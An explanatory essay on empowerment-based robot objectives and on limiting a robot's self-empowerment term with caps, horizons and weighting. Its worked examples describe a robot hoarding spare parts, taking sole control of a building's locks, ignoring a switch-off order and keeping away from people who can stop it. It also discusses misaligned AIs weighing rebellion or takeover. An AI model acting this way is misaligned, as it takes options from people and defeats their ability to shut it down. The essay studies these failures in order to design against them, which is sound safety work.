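# Limiting a robot's self-empowerment term: caps, short horizons, physical integrity and maintenance goals

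## Why a robot's own options enter its objective, and how they come to dominate

Empowerment measures how much an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a video game character, could change what it later perceives. Computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005, and researchers have since used it to give machines something sensible to do when nobody has set them a task. Other things being equal, a machine that uses empowerment this way moves towards situations in which it has more options.

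Some designs for robots that share homes and workplaces with people apply the measure to both the people and the robot. The robot should keep people's options open and, with lower priority, its own, so that it does not run out of power, get stuck or break down. The second goal sets no limit on how many options are enough, so a robot with time to spare can raise its score by collecting another tool, another battery or the key to another door. This is option hoarding, in which a robot gathers or guards means of action beyond what its work needs because more options score higher.

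Designers can limit the second instruction by capping the value of the robot's own options, counting only what the robot could do within a few steps, or counting only the working order of its body. They can also replace the instruction with explicit maintenance goals, such as a minimum battery charge, or remove it. Few experiments have tested these limits directly, so much of the case for and against each one rests on how the robot's options enter the objective.

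### What the measure counts

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) opens with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and they decide this without comparing whole future lives with and without it. Salge and colleagues see this as a general preference for being prepared, and they offer empowerment as a way to measure it.

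The number comes from information theory. Picture the robot's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The robot feeds in a sequence of actions, A, and some steps later its sensors register a result, S. The mutual information between the two is

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the result before anyone knows the actions, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit. The size of the difference depends on how often the robot would pick each sequence, so the definition takes the mix p(a) that makes it largest:

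E = max I(A;S), with the maximum over all p(a).

Information theorists call this quantity the channel capacity. In plain words, empowerment is the number of distinguishable outcomes an agent could bring about within a set number of steps, measured on a logarithmic scale. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who proposed the measure in 2005, stress in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) that an option must be visible to the agent as well as available, so a lever adds nothing to empowerment if the agent's sensors never register its effect.

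Empowerment depends only on what the agent could do. Computing it involves finding the mix of actions that attains the maximum, but the agent never has to act that way. An agent might therefore prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, yet never jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom. To act on the measure, an agent typically works out the empowerment of each situation it could reach next and takes the action that leads to the highest.

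In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one result, the remaining uncertainty H(S|A) is zero and the formula shrinks to

E = log2(number of reachable outcomes).

A robot that can step in four directions on an open grid has 2 bits of one-step empowerment. With 32 reachable outcomes it would have 5 bits, and each additional bit requires twice as many outcomes. Unreliable actions lower empowerment. A switch that works nine times in ten and does the opposite the tenth time gives about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If every action leads to the same result, or the result is pure chance, empowerment is zero.

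The designer still has to choose the measurement horizon and the sensors. The horizon, n, is the number of steps over which the robot counts its possible outcomes. With five actions there are 5^n sequences, so the count soon requires a lot of computation as n grows. The choice of sensors determines which differences in the world count as different outcomes.

### Three capacities in place of three laws

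*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) most clearly states the idea of giving a robot both instructions at once. Under Isaac Asimov's three laws, from his 1940s science fiction, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Robots cannot apply these rules as written because nobody can give them a dependable grasp of words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. Salge and Polani keep the intent of the laws but replace their wording with three channel capacities.

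Human empowerment (E_H) measures how much the person's actions can affect what the person senses, as the robot estimates it. A robot that raises E_H keeps out of the person's way and removes obstacles, which roughly covers Asimov's First Law. In one simulation, a laser blocks the person's path. The beam doesn't harm the robot, and E_H is highest when the robot stands in it so the person can pass.

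Human-to-robot transfer empowerment measures how much the person's actions can affect what the robot senses. It is high when the robot stays where the person can affect it and reacts to the person reliably. Salge and Polani link it to Asimov's Second Law, though they admit it is far from obeying spoken orders. A person could at best learn which gestures produce which reactions.

Robot empowerment measures how much the robot's actions can affect what its own sensors detect, and it stands in for the Third Law. When it is part of the robot's objective, it is called the self-empowerment term (E_R). Salge and Polani intended the three quantities as secondary criteria, not a complete ethics, to help a robot that already has a job choose among about equally good ways of doing it.

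E_R can act as a drive to self-preservation. A robot that has burnt out, drained its battery or fallen into a pit can bring about no outcomes, so its empowerment is zero. The designer does not need to list the dangers or set a penalty for each. Empowerment can also start to fall before a disaster happens. A robot that backs into a narrow corner loses options step by step, and the decline serves as a warning. Salge and Polani cite a real robot, built by Leu and colleagues in 2013, that followed a person around a room by a hard-coded routine while also trying to maintain its empowerment. It kept away from walls and would not enter a tight passage.

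Counting a robot's options is a good stand-in for measuring its safety when it has few of them. When it has many, the argument has to be that more options give it more ways to avoid trouble. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) makes roughly this argument, saying that greater empowerment corresponds, in expectation, to greater integrity of the agent. That is plausible on average, but a robot with two hundred charged batteries is hardly safer than one with two. The number of options can keep growing after the robot's need for safety has been met.

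In Salge and Polani's simulation, a safety mechanism switches the robot off when it comes too close to the person. The robot's empowerment is therefore zero in the area around the person, which appears black on their map. A robot that followed E_R alone would keep its distance from the people who can stop it. They note that a better forecast of where the person is heading reduces the uncertainty around this zone, and that a person who feeds or repairs the robot could make it attractive to be nearby again, but being switched off would still have a value of zero.

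### Weights, rankings and a companion that saves itself

The three quantities need a rule for combining them. Under lexical priority, which Asimov's laws use, the lower term counts only when plans tie on the higher one, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Under weighted priority, the robot multiplies the lower term by a small weight w and adds it to the higher one. Much research avoids combining the terms. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for instance, has each agent follow a policy that maximises either its own empowerment or another agent's.

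Salge and Polani are uneasy about both rules. They challenge the lexical rule with a thought experiment in which a robot must either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth perish. Under strict ranking, the robot must let them all perish, which most people would think absurd. A weighted sum avoids this result, but it is unclear whether any particular weights would be more than arbitrary. Salge and Polani hope that considering human empowerment over a long enough horizon would supply the trade-off by itself, which would make a separate E_R unnecessary.

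In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton built a small dungeon game in which a computer-controlled companion accompanies a player. The companion picks the action with the highest weighted sum of three expected values: the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), the companion's influence on what the player perceives (0.3), and the companion's own empowerment (0.2). It measures each over two of the agent's own moves. In one scenario, where enemies threaten both characters at once, the companion first steps out of the line of fire and lets the player take a hit, then kills the player's attacker, and finally deals with its own.

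The companion saved itself first only when the player would lose some health but survive. When the experimenters repeated the scenario with the player one hit from death, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player. Salge and Polani think the companion's choice to save itself in the first case was in the player's interest, since keeping a bodyguard was worth the loss of a health point.

The arithmetic probably explains both outcomes. A dead companion has no options and no influence on the player, so its death removes the terms with weights 0.2 and 0.3. The player's death removes the player's own term, weighted 0.5, and most likely the influence term as well, since a dead player perceives nothing new. If the three values are of similar size, the companion's death lowers the total by about 0.5 and the player's by about 0.8, while an injury to the player lowers it by only a fraction of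 0.5. Injury has this effect only because Guckelsberger and his co-authors made actions fail more often as health declines. In most games a character at half health acts as well as one at full health, so a companion that looks two moves ahead would see no loss of options from an injury.

Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by trial and error. When the influence term's weight was below 0.3, for example, the companion would no longer follow the player through a narrow corridor, where it has few options of its own. They warn that the weights might not suit another game, and as one solution they suggest the lexical rule, with the player's empowerment first. Salge, who co-wrote both papers, argued the opposite a year later.

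They also met the problem of the switched-off robot in another form. The companion's model of the player treated every possible move as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so the companion avoided the player's line of fire. They therefore added a trust assumption, which excludes from the companion's forecast any player actions that would probably kill it. This reduces the avoidance but does not change the companion's objective, and the forecast is wrong when a person does mean to stop the machine.

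The companion experiment provides limited evidence about hoarding because its game offered nothing to hoard. The characters could only step, shoot or wait, and health packs and ammunition were left for future work.

### What agents do with a world they can change

The evidence on gathering and building comes from agents that maximise only their own empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put such agents in a world of cubic blocks, much like Minecraft. Each turn, an agent had twelve possible actions, which let it move, pick up a block, place one, destroy the one it carried, or do nothing. It valued a situation by running 1,000 random 15-step action sequences through an exact model of the world and counting the different positions in which it ended up. It then took the action that led to the highest count.

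The agent was placed in a space three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth up to the fifth level. What it had done after 1,000 turns depended on its body. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the material to build staircases towards the top. An agent that could fly destroyed the blocks along the central axis, since they were only in its way. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed put, because a hole would have trapped it.

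The behaviour was more striking in worlds with lava, which killed any agent that touched it. In one, a stream of lava divided the world in two. The agents usually fetched a block from a safe distance, laid it over the stream and crossed, although they never planned more than one step ahead. Picking up the block already raised their score because it brought the far bank within their 15-step measurement horizon. In another world, the lava spread from a corner. No agent died in about 50 trials. Most ended up on a small island they had made, others dug a cave and sealed the entrance, and a few stopped the flow with dams and trenches.

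The measure therefore favours rebuilding the surroundings whenever that opens up more positions, even when survival doesn't require it. The staircases, for example, were not a response to danger. The first experiment also bears on people. At each turn, Salge and colleagues computed how much empowerment an agent with a different body would have had in the same spot. The climber's objective did not refer to these other agents. Its building sometimes happened to suit the flyer, but mostly did not, and the finished world gave the flyer and the non-climber less empowerment than it gave the climber.

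These agents could carry only one block at a time, and they counted only positions, so the experiment shows reshaping but gives little evidence about stockpiling. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing stockpiling. Its agents trained with no reward except their own empowerment in a version of Crafter, a large survival game with wood to cut, tools to make and monsters to fight. They gathered many different materials, built a crafting table and then tools, killed or dodged zombies, and early in training put up a rough house of plants and tables. After a billion training steps they reached 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, against about 5.5 for the best earlier methods that explore without external rewards.

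Ji and colleagues trained some agents only to stay alive, giving them one point for every step survived. These agents learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting. Whatever the empowerment agents did beyond what these agents learned was more than self-preservation required.

The Crafter result needs a large caveat, because the experimenters defined empowerment over the agent's inventory, which naturally led the agent to collect possessions. They chose this definition for a sensible reason, to keep the agent from simply raising and lowering its own hunger and health. Still, the two experiments together suggest that agents accumulate whatever the designer counts, which was reachable places in one and possessions in the other. Neither experiment included a person whose options the agent was supposed to protect.

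*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an agent of this kind can get stuck on any controllable object with many states, whether or not the object is useful. It lists the need for energy, a changing environment, and other agents who interfere or compete as things that might draw the agent away. It also notes that a competitor may just as well give the agent a reason to defend the object, or that two agents may settle into keeping one object each.

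### Dock, Stockpile and Takeover

In an example with made-up numbers, a service robot has finished its work for the night in a building where one person lives. If it stays on its dock, it can produce 16 different outcomes within its measurement horizon, which is 4 bits. If it collects eight unused parts and batteries from the basement, each adds one independent choice, to use it or not, which brings the robot to 12 bits. If it instead takes sole control of the building's twenty door locks and switches, it has 4 + 20 = 24 bits. The person has 5 bits of options in the first two cases. In the third, the person's possible outcomes fall from 32 to 16, a loss of one bit.

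| Plan | E_H | E_R | E_H + 0.1 × E_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 5 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Stockpile unused batteries and parts | 5 | 12 | 6.2 |
| Take over the building | 4 | 24 | 6.4 |

Lexical priority rules out Takeover, which scores worst on the human term. Dock and Stockpile tie at 5 on that term, so the robot's own term breaks the tie, and the robot stockpiles. Even a weight of 0.1 on the robot's own term leads to Takeover instead. Compared with Stockpile, Takeover loses the person one bit but gains the robot twelve, which add 1.2 to the objective after weighting.

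Reducing the weight w helps only to a limited extent. Takeover beats Stockpile whenever w is above 1/12 (about 0.083). Below that the robot stockpiles, and no positive weight makes it stay on the dock. The threshold also falls as Takeover gives the robot more options. At w = 0.01, Takeover wins if E_R is above 112 bits, which a large building with about 110 independent locks and switches would supply. The weight sets how much the robot's options count against the person's, so Takeover wins at any fixed positive weight if it gives the robot enough options.

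### How often the human term ties

Lexical priority looks much safer in this example, and its one failure depends on a tie. Salge and Polani doubt that ties occur, because they expect there is always some small gradient in human empowerment. A strict ranking would then amount to maximising E_H and would override everything else. If they are right, the robot in the basement would leave the batteries alone if carrying them past the person's door reduced the person's empowerment by a thousandth of a bit. It would also let its own battery run flat for the sake of the same amount, which they also object to.

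Their own simulation suggests the opposite. In the laser scenario, the map of human empowerment is flat except near the beam and near the person. They explain that elsewhere the robot does not interact with the person's actions and perceptions at all, so its exact position makes no difference. A robot alone in a basement at night is in the same situation. Nothing it does affects E_H within the horizon, so E_R determines every choice.

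The two statements are compatible because they apply to different horizons. Over a few steps, what the robot does in the basement doesn't affect the person. Over a year, the missing batteries may matter to somebody, and a robot with a good enough model would find differences between options that look equal over a few steps. Ties are therefore common for robots with short horizons and simple models, which are the only robots anyone can currently build with this method.

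Exact ties could also disappear for a worse reason, which is that a robot that estimates empowerment by sampling gets slightly different numbers each time. In the spreading-lava trials of 2014, the early estimates for the available actions all lay between 55 and 65 reachable positions. Salge and his co-authors observed that with estimates this close, the randomness could easily change their order. A strict ranking based on such estimates would reflect the noise.

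The usual fix is to add a tolerance, ε. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it in stages, keeping all policies within ε of the best on the first objective, then choosing among those by the second, and so on. This lets E_R affect the choice again. With ε at half a bit, the robot in the example still stockpiles. With ε at one full bit, Takeover is close enough to the best human score to be kept, and it wins on E_R by 24 to 12. A tolerance wide enough to ignore noise also lets the robot lower the human score by up to that amount.

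### Whether the logarithm already restrains hoarding

A sceptic could argue that the problem is smaller than it looks because empowerment has diminishing returns. It is measured on a logarithmic scale, so each further bit requires doubling the number of possible outcomes.

The sceptic is right when the robot is only gaining more of the same thing. Suppose a robot uses battery packs to roam over open ground, so that the number of places it can reach grows with the square of its charge. Going from one pack to two adds 2 bits, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds about 0.003. A robot that faces any penalty for fetching batteries would soon stop.

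Independent options behave differently because their outcomes multiply. One switch has two settings, two switches have four combinations, and k switches have 2^k, whose base-2 logarithm is k. The thousandth switch therefore adds one bit, as much as the first. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) formally require the same additivity of their measure of human power, which is also logarithmic. If a situation consists of two parts that do not interact, the power in the whole must be the sum of the power in the parts. They add that power might plausibly grow linearly with money if one can pay others to make independent choices in one's favour. Their measure counts the goals a person can attain and differs from channel capacity in several ways, but capacity also adds up across independent channels.

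The logarithm therefore reduces the gain from a tenth identical battery but not from a tenth lock. Takeover's 24 bits come from the locks, accounts and machines. The definition does set one ceiling, since an agent cannot produce more outcomes than it has action sequences. In the block world, with twelve actions and 15 steps, that ceiling is about 54 bits. The agents there reached only some 60 positions, or about 6 bits, so the ceiling was far too high to limit them.

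### Four cases for any remedy

The free stockpile is the Stockpile plan. There are useful things that nobody else is using, and taking them leaves the robot's estimate of E_H unchanged. The robot should take only what its work requires. With the self-empowerment term as it stands, it takes all of them, both under lexical priority and at every positive weight below 1/12. At weights above 1/12, it also takes the building.

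A slowly draining battery shows why the robot's objective should include E_R. While the robot is away from its dock, it can reach slightly fewer places every hour. E_R should lead it to go back and recharge in good time, without anybody having to foresee this particular problem. This is what the designers wanted, provided that the human term doesn't completely outweigh E_R. A remedy can fail by removing the robot's reason to recharge, or by letting it notice the need too late.

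Salge and Polani rightly say that halting can be harmful when a robot is in the middle of something vital, so assume that nothing depends on the robot when the person tells it to switch off. Suppose also that being able to stop it is worth one of the person's 5 bits. At a weight of 0.1, complying scores 5 + 0 = 5.0 and ignoring the order from its dock scores 4 + 0.4 = 4.4, so the robot stops. If it has already built up its stockpile in quiet hours, carrying on scores 4 + 1.2 = 5.2, so the robot ignores the order. Lexical priority makes the robot obey in both situations, but only if its estimate of E_H includes the person's option of stopping it. If the estimate leaves that out, the human term ties and the robot keeps running.

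The last case is a rare emergency. A pipe bursts, a door jams, and the person is trapped with options close to zero. A spare battery and a lifting tool that had seemed surplus until then would get the door open. A robot that kept only what its daily work required may be unable to help. If this happens once in a thousand nights and the person loses all 5 bits, having the equipment ready adds an average of 0.005 bits of E_H a night. Under lexical priority, even that tiny amount would be enough to break the tie in favour of keeping the two items for the person's sake. The robot would need a forecast that reaches a thousand nights ahead, and the agents in these experiments looked only a few steps ahead or, in Crafter, the length of a game.

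## Capping the value of the robot's own options

Takeover wins in the example because the robot's score keeps rising with every lock it controls. The most direct remedy is to choose a level, c, above which further options add nothing. A hard cap changes the robot's term to min(E_R, c), which equals E_R up to c and stays at c from then on. Smooth saturation instead uses a curve that rises ever more slowly towards c without reaching it. One such curve is c(1 − 2^(−E_R/c)), where each additional c bits of E_R halve the remaining distance to c.

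A building manager could instead limit the robot's physical possessions, say to two batteries and no keys. But more options would still raise the robot's score, so it would have a reason to look for ones the rule doesn't list, such as a borrowed tool or an online account that opens doors. A rule against taking parts from the basement would prevent Stockpile but not Takeover. Physical limits alone have to withstand a robot that gains by getting around them, and adding a cap removes that gain. A cautious designer may still want physical limits as well as a cap, because they can hold even when the designer has got the objective wrong.

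### The most a capped robot can cost the person

Suppose the robot maximises E_H + w·min(E_R, c). Compare the plan it chooses with the plan that would be best for the person. The robot chose its plan because that plan scored at least as well:

E_H(chosen) + w·min(E_R(chosen), c) ≥ E_H(best) + w·min(E_R(best), c).

Moving the terms around gives the person's loss:

E_H(best) − E_H(chosen) ≤ w·[min(E_R(chosen), c) − min(E_R(best), c)].

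Empowerment is never negative, so both capped values lie between 0 and c, and the bracketed term cannot exceed c. The person therefore loses at most w·c bits, however many locks the robot could control. The proof uses only these bounds of 0 and c, so it also works for the smooth curve.

With w = 0.1 and c = 4, the person can lose at most 0.4 bits. A loss of 0.4 bits leaves 2^(−0.4), or about 76%, of the person's possible outcomes, so a person with 32 outcomes could lose up to about 24% of them. To prevent the loss of even one of the 32, w·c must be below log2(32/31), or about 0.046, which means w must be below about 0.0115 when c = 4. For a person with 1,024 outcomes and the same cap, w must be below about 0.00035.

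The drawback of such small weights is that the robot's own survival can also count for at most w·c. At w = 0.0115, the robot would drive into a pit to gain the person a twentieth of a bit.

The bound describes the worst case, which arises only when the person's best plan leaves the robot with no options. If that plan leaves the robot at or above the cap, the bracket is zero or less and the person loses nothing. The dock gives the robot 4 bits, which equals the cap, so in the building at night the robot has no reason to make the person worse off. The allowance matters when the robot is stuck, nearly out of charge or about to be switched off.

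The proof also assumes that the robot's estimate of E_H is accurate. If that estimate can be wrong by up to δ bits for any plan, the true loss can reach w·c + 2δ, because the robot may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one. An error of 0.2 bits would double the maximum loss from 0.4 to 0.8 bits.

### How the allowance adds up over time

Robots usually plan over many steps and maximise a sum in which later steps count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, each step counts 1% less than the one before. The same comparison between the chosen plan and the best one still works, but it now limits only the total:

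total discounted loss ≤ w·c / (1 − γ) = 0.4 / 0.01 = 40 bit-steps,

where a bit-step is the loss of one bit for one step. As a weighted average this is still 0.4 bits a step. Nothing in the sum spreads the loss evenly, though, so the robot could remove all five of the person's bits for about eight steps and none after that. If a step is a second, the person waits briefly at a locked door. If a step is an hour, the person loses a working day. At γ = 0.999 the allowance would cover about 80 steps.

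Discounting also gives distant losses little weight. If an irreversible action now causes the permanent loss of all five bits 252 steps later, the discounted loss is just under 40 bit-steps, so the guarantee permits it.

A robot would use up an allowance this large only if the person's best plan permanently left it with no options, while another plan kept it at its cap. An order to switch off permanently creates that choice. By ignoring the order, the robot gains 0.4 at every step, or 40 in total after discounting. If doing so reduces E_H by one bit for 50 steps, the discounted loss is about 39.5, which is less than the gain, so the robot keeps running. A designer who wants to protect the person at every moment would need a separate rule that E_H must never fall below a set level, because the cap limits only the total loss over time.

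### The capped robot in the building at night

With w = 0.1 and c = 4, the three plans score as follows for a single choice.

| Plan | E_H | E_R | No cap | Hard cap | Smooth saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 5 | 4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Stockpile | 5 | 12 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.35 |
| Takeover | 4 | 24 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 4.39 |

Both forms reject Takeover by a wide margin. More locks would not change this, since the robot's term can add at most 0.4 and the person loses a whole bit under Takeover. With the hard cap, a robot with a stockpile scores 4.4 for ignoring an order to switch off, down from 5.2, and 5.0 for obeying, so in a single choice it obeys.

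The hard cap and smooth saturation give different results for the free stockpile. Under the hard cap, Dock and Stockpile tie at 5.4, so the objective gives the robot no reason to prefer either. Any small penalty for effort or energy would keep it on the dock. Under smooth saturation, Stockpile still scores 0.15 higher, so the robot goes down to the basement for the parts unless the penalty for effort exceeds 0.15.

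This difference is sharper under lexical priority. A smoothly saturating curve always rises, so it ranks tied plans exactly as E_R does when their outcomes are certain. Smooth saturation then has no effect on which plan the robot chooses, while a hard cap removes its reason to stockpile.

None of the agents in the block world, the dungeon game or Crafter had a cap, so these results come from arithmetic rather than from those experiments.

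### Weights that behave like a ranking

A cap also lets a designer get the effect of a strict ranking from a weighted sum. Suppose any two plans that differ in E_H differ by at least a fixed minimum. If w·c is below that minimum, the robot's term can never outweigh a difference in the human term, so it affects the choice only between plans with equal E_H. Without a cap, no positive weight guarantees this.

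Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds a complete design on this principle. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five separate utilities: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects that close off future possibilities, and doing its task. The agent adds them up with weights α1 to α5, which decrease in that order. The first four utilities have fixed ranges, and Nayebi assumes that the task utility lies between −B and B.

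The basic result concerns a game with one round. The agent can act at once, propose an action and wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off. Nayebi requires these gaps between the weights, where d is the size of the smallest possible penalty for side effects:

α1 > α3 + ½α4 + Bα5

α3 > ½α4 + Bα5

α4 > (2B/d)α5

The proof compares an agent that sometimes acts without approval with one that waits at those moments but is otherwise identical. Waiting raises the deference score from −1 to +1, a gain of 2α1. In the worst case, it also loses 2α3 on truthfulness, α4 on side effects and 2Bα5 on the task. The first condition makes the gain larger than the sum of these losses, so the best policy always waits. The losses don't include α2 because waiting leaves the off switch intact. Similar comparisons show that the best policy never lies and never incurs an avoidable side-effect penalty. Within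 those limits, it does its task as well as it can.

If B and d are both 1, weights as small as 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. The required weights grow with B, so no finite weights would work for an unbounded task utility. They also grow as the smallest penalties shrink. If the smallest side-effect penalty is 0.01 instead of 1, the fourth weight must be more than 200 times the fifth.

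That last condition is hard to meet for human empowerment. Nayebi can assume a smallest penalty because the penalty takes only a limited set of values. Human empowerment can change by a thousandth of a bit or less, especially when actions are unreliable, so the designer has to decide which differences are too small to protect. Below that size, a weighted sum lets the robot reduce the person's options to increase its own.

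Nayebi also shows that if the agent in the one-round game learns its utilities or plans imperfectly, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or causes an avoidable side effect is at most proportional to the error. Wider gaps between the weights reduce this probability further. An agent can meet all these conditions and still be useless or harmful, so the proof that people benefit needs further assumptions, chiefly that the human switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse than stopping.

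The result is weaker over many rounds, for much the same reason that the 0.4-bit guarantee grew to 40 bit-steps. The advantage of behaving well now must exceed everything the agent could lose later by doing so. Nayebi finds that when γ is at least one half, raising the top weight cannot achieve this, because it also raises the possible later losses. The fallback is reward clipping, or cutting off rewards beyond a set size.

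Clipping every step equally wouldn't help, however. If each step's reward lies between −K and K, behaving well now can gain at most 2K, while the worst later loss is 2Kγ/(1 − γ), which is at least as large when γ is one half or more. At γ = 0.99 it is 99 times as large. The clip would have to reduce later rewards more than present ones. Because the proof is worst-case, an agent built this way might still behave well, but the theorem does not cover the discount factors robots normally use. Nayebi lists setting the gaps automatically as unfinished work and suggests widening them as γ approaches 1.

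*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives up finite weights instead. In its model, an instruction to shut down matters infinitely more than the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying it. "Non-Archimedean" refers to number systems that contain infinitely large ratios. This removes the need to choose gaps, and the person would no longer need a cap as protection against trades. The robot in the basement would still need one, because its stockpile takes nothing away from the person.

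### The wider case for objectives that level off

The smooth curve has the same shape as the one that Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends for AI systems in general. The paper proposes training AIs to value each further unit of money, computing power or other resources less than the last. The model is u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx), where x is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. With α = 0.01, the AI prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

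The proposal is meant for AIs that come out of training with the wrong goals and might rebel. Suppose such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that there is a 51% chance people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it about 98% of what a successful rebellion would bring. With α = 0.01, about $394 is enough, however much the rebellion would bring.

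This argument depends on the ceiling. Forethought points out that if the AI's utility had no upper limit, some possible prize would always be large enough to make it rebel. The uncapped robot has the same weakness in a building with enough locks.

In Forethought's proposal, however, the curve makes an AI choose a likelier small prize over a gamble on a huge one. The robot is certain to get the free stockpile and risks nothing by taking it, so an AI that followed Forethought's curve would take it too. Forethought accepts that these AIs would still prefer more resources to fewer, and that AIs with no such preference might be better. It doubts that developers could train the preference away, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. That reason hardly applies to E_R, which the designer writes into the objective by hand.

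Only some objections to risk-averse AIs also apply to capped robots. One objection is that an AI that dislikes risk would be less useful. Forethought compares such an AI to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but can be paid to take sensible risks with the fund's money. A cap on E_R separates the robot's own stake from its work for the person even more cleanly, because it does not limit the robot's effort on the person's behalf.

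Another problem is that Forethought's curve has an upper limit but no lower limit. An AI that applied it to the state of the world would give up an almost certain enormous gain to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of a bad enough loss. Forethought therefore advises developers not to combine the curve with a goal such as maximising human welfare without constraints. The robot's version does not have this problem, because empowerment cannot fall below zero and the curve stays between 0 and c.

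Levelling off also gives little protection against an AI that is nearly certain to succeed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a defender of the proposal calculated that an AI with a salary worth $800 in total would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. Critics answer that this only postpones rebellion until nobody can stop it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the proposal removes "warning shots", early failed attempts that would alert people to the danger. The reply was that people could pay a misaligned AI to reveal itself, which would alert them without the damage.

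In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter, Ryan, argued that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than evidence from a paid deal. The defender replied that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, so waiting for failed attempts would be dangerous. Ryan would still choose risk-averse AIs over risk-neutral ones if developers could reliably produce either. A capped robot raises a smaller version of Ryan's worry. A basement full of hoarded parts would show the owner that something was wrong with the robot's objective. A cap would remove that sign without correcting the robot's model of what the person needs.

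Developers may not be able to produce such AIs reliably. A robot that calculates E_R can have a cap written into its formula, but a large neural network has to learn the preference. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether two Qwen and two Gemma language models could be trained to be risk-averse. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character with α = 0.01 and trained each model to answer as it would if given the description. The training questions were open-ended, unlike the multiple-choice questions in the main test.

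On the main test, both Gemma models learned the preference almost as well as if they could still read the description, while the Qwen models improved much less. When the format changed, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended action about 90% and 95% of the time on average, against 46–57% for versions trained directly on the original format. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down good bets near the point where it should have been indifferent. All four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards, which nobody had intended. Dhoot and colleagues also describe earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over only partly to extremely high stakes.

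These models answered questions about hypothetical choices, mostly about money, so the results are weak evidence of how a robot would act in a house. They do suggest that a learned limit may be higher or lower than the designer intended.

### Choosing the level of the cap

The guarantee depends only on the product w·c, but the cap c alone determines when the robot no longer has a reason to gain more options. Under lexical priority there is no weight, so c determines only this stopping point.

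Small changes in c matter a great deal because each bit doubles the number of outcomes the robot is rewarded for, from 16 at a cap of 4 bits to 256 at a cap of 8. If the robot has 4 bits on its dock, raising the cap from 4 to 8 gives it a reason to fetch four more spare parts. With w = 0.1, the higher cap also doubles the person's possible loss, from 0.4 to 0.8 bits.

If the cap is too low, the robot may not turn back in time to recharge. Suppose a fully charged robot can reach 1,024 places, or 10 bits, and the number of places grows with the square of its charge. With a cap of 4 bits, the capped value stays the same until only 16 places are left, at one-eighth of a full charge. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead has no reason to turn back before then, when the dock may already be out of reach. With a cap of 8 bits, the value starts to fall at half charge. The smooth curve starts to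 fall as soon as the robot loses one place, so the robot would return in good time, but the same slope also gives it a reason to go to the basement for spare parts.

The right cap also depends on the robot's sensors. Suppose the 16 outcomes on the dock are positions on the floor, and a new camera lets the robot distinguish positions half as far apart in both directions. Each old position becomes four, so the robot's score rises from 4 bits to 6 even though it can't do anything new. With the cap still at 4 bits, the robot could lose three-quarters of those outcomes before its capped value fell. If a dirty lens instead leaves the robot able to distinguish only four positions, its score drops to 2 bits, and it has a reason to fetch two spare parts to make up the difference.

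The cap limits only the options the robot counts, so if its estimate misses some, its real control over the building may be much greater. With 1,000 random action sequences, the block-world agents of 2014 could never count more than 1,000 outcomes, or just under 10 bits. An agent with a cap of 10 bits would therefore always appear to be below its cap, whatever it controlled. Random sequences also miss options that need exact steps. A robot that knows the six-digit code to a safe would almost never open it by pressing keys at random, so its estimate would leave the safe out.

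A designer could sensibly measure E_R for a healthy robot on its dock, using the same sensors, number of steps and estimation method as in service, and set c slightly above the result. The designer would have to repeat the measurement if any of those three changed. Even then, noise in the estimate gives the robot some reason to keep E_R above c, to be more certain of reaching the cap.

### Spare capacity in an emergency

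A cap can leave the robot without equipment it needs in an emergency such as the burst pipe. The uncapped robot would have had the spare battery and the lifting tool, along with six other things nobody needed. With a hard cap of 4 bits, the robot's self-empowerment term doesn't reward keeping them, because the robot already reaches the cap on its dock. Only the person's own term can still favour keeping them, and only if the robot forecasts far enough ahead to include an accident this rare.

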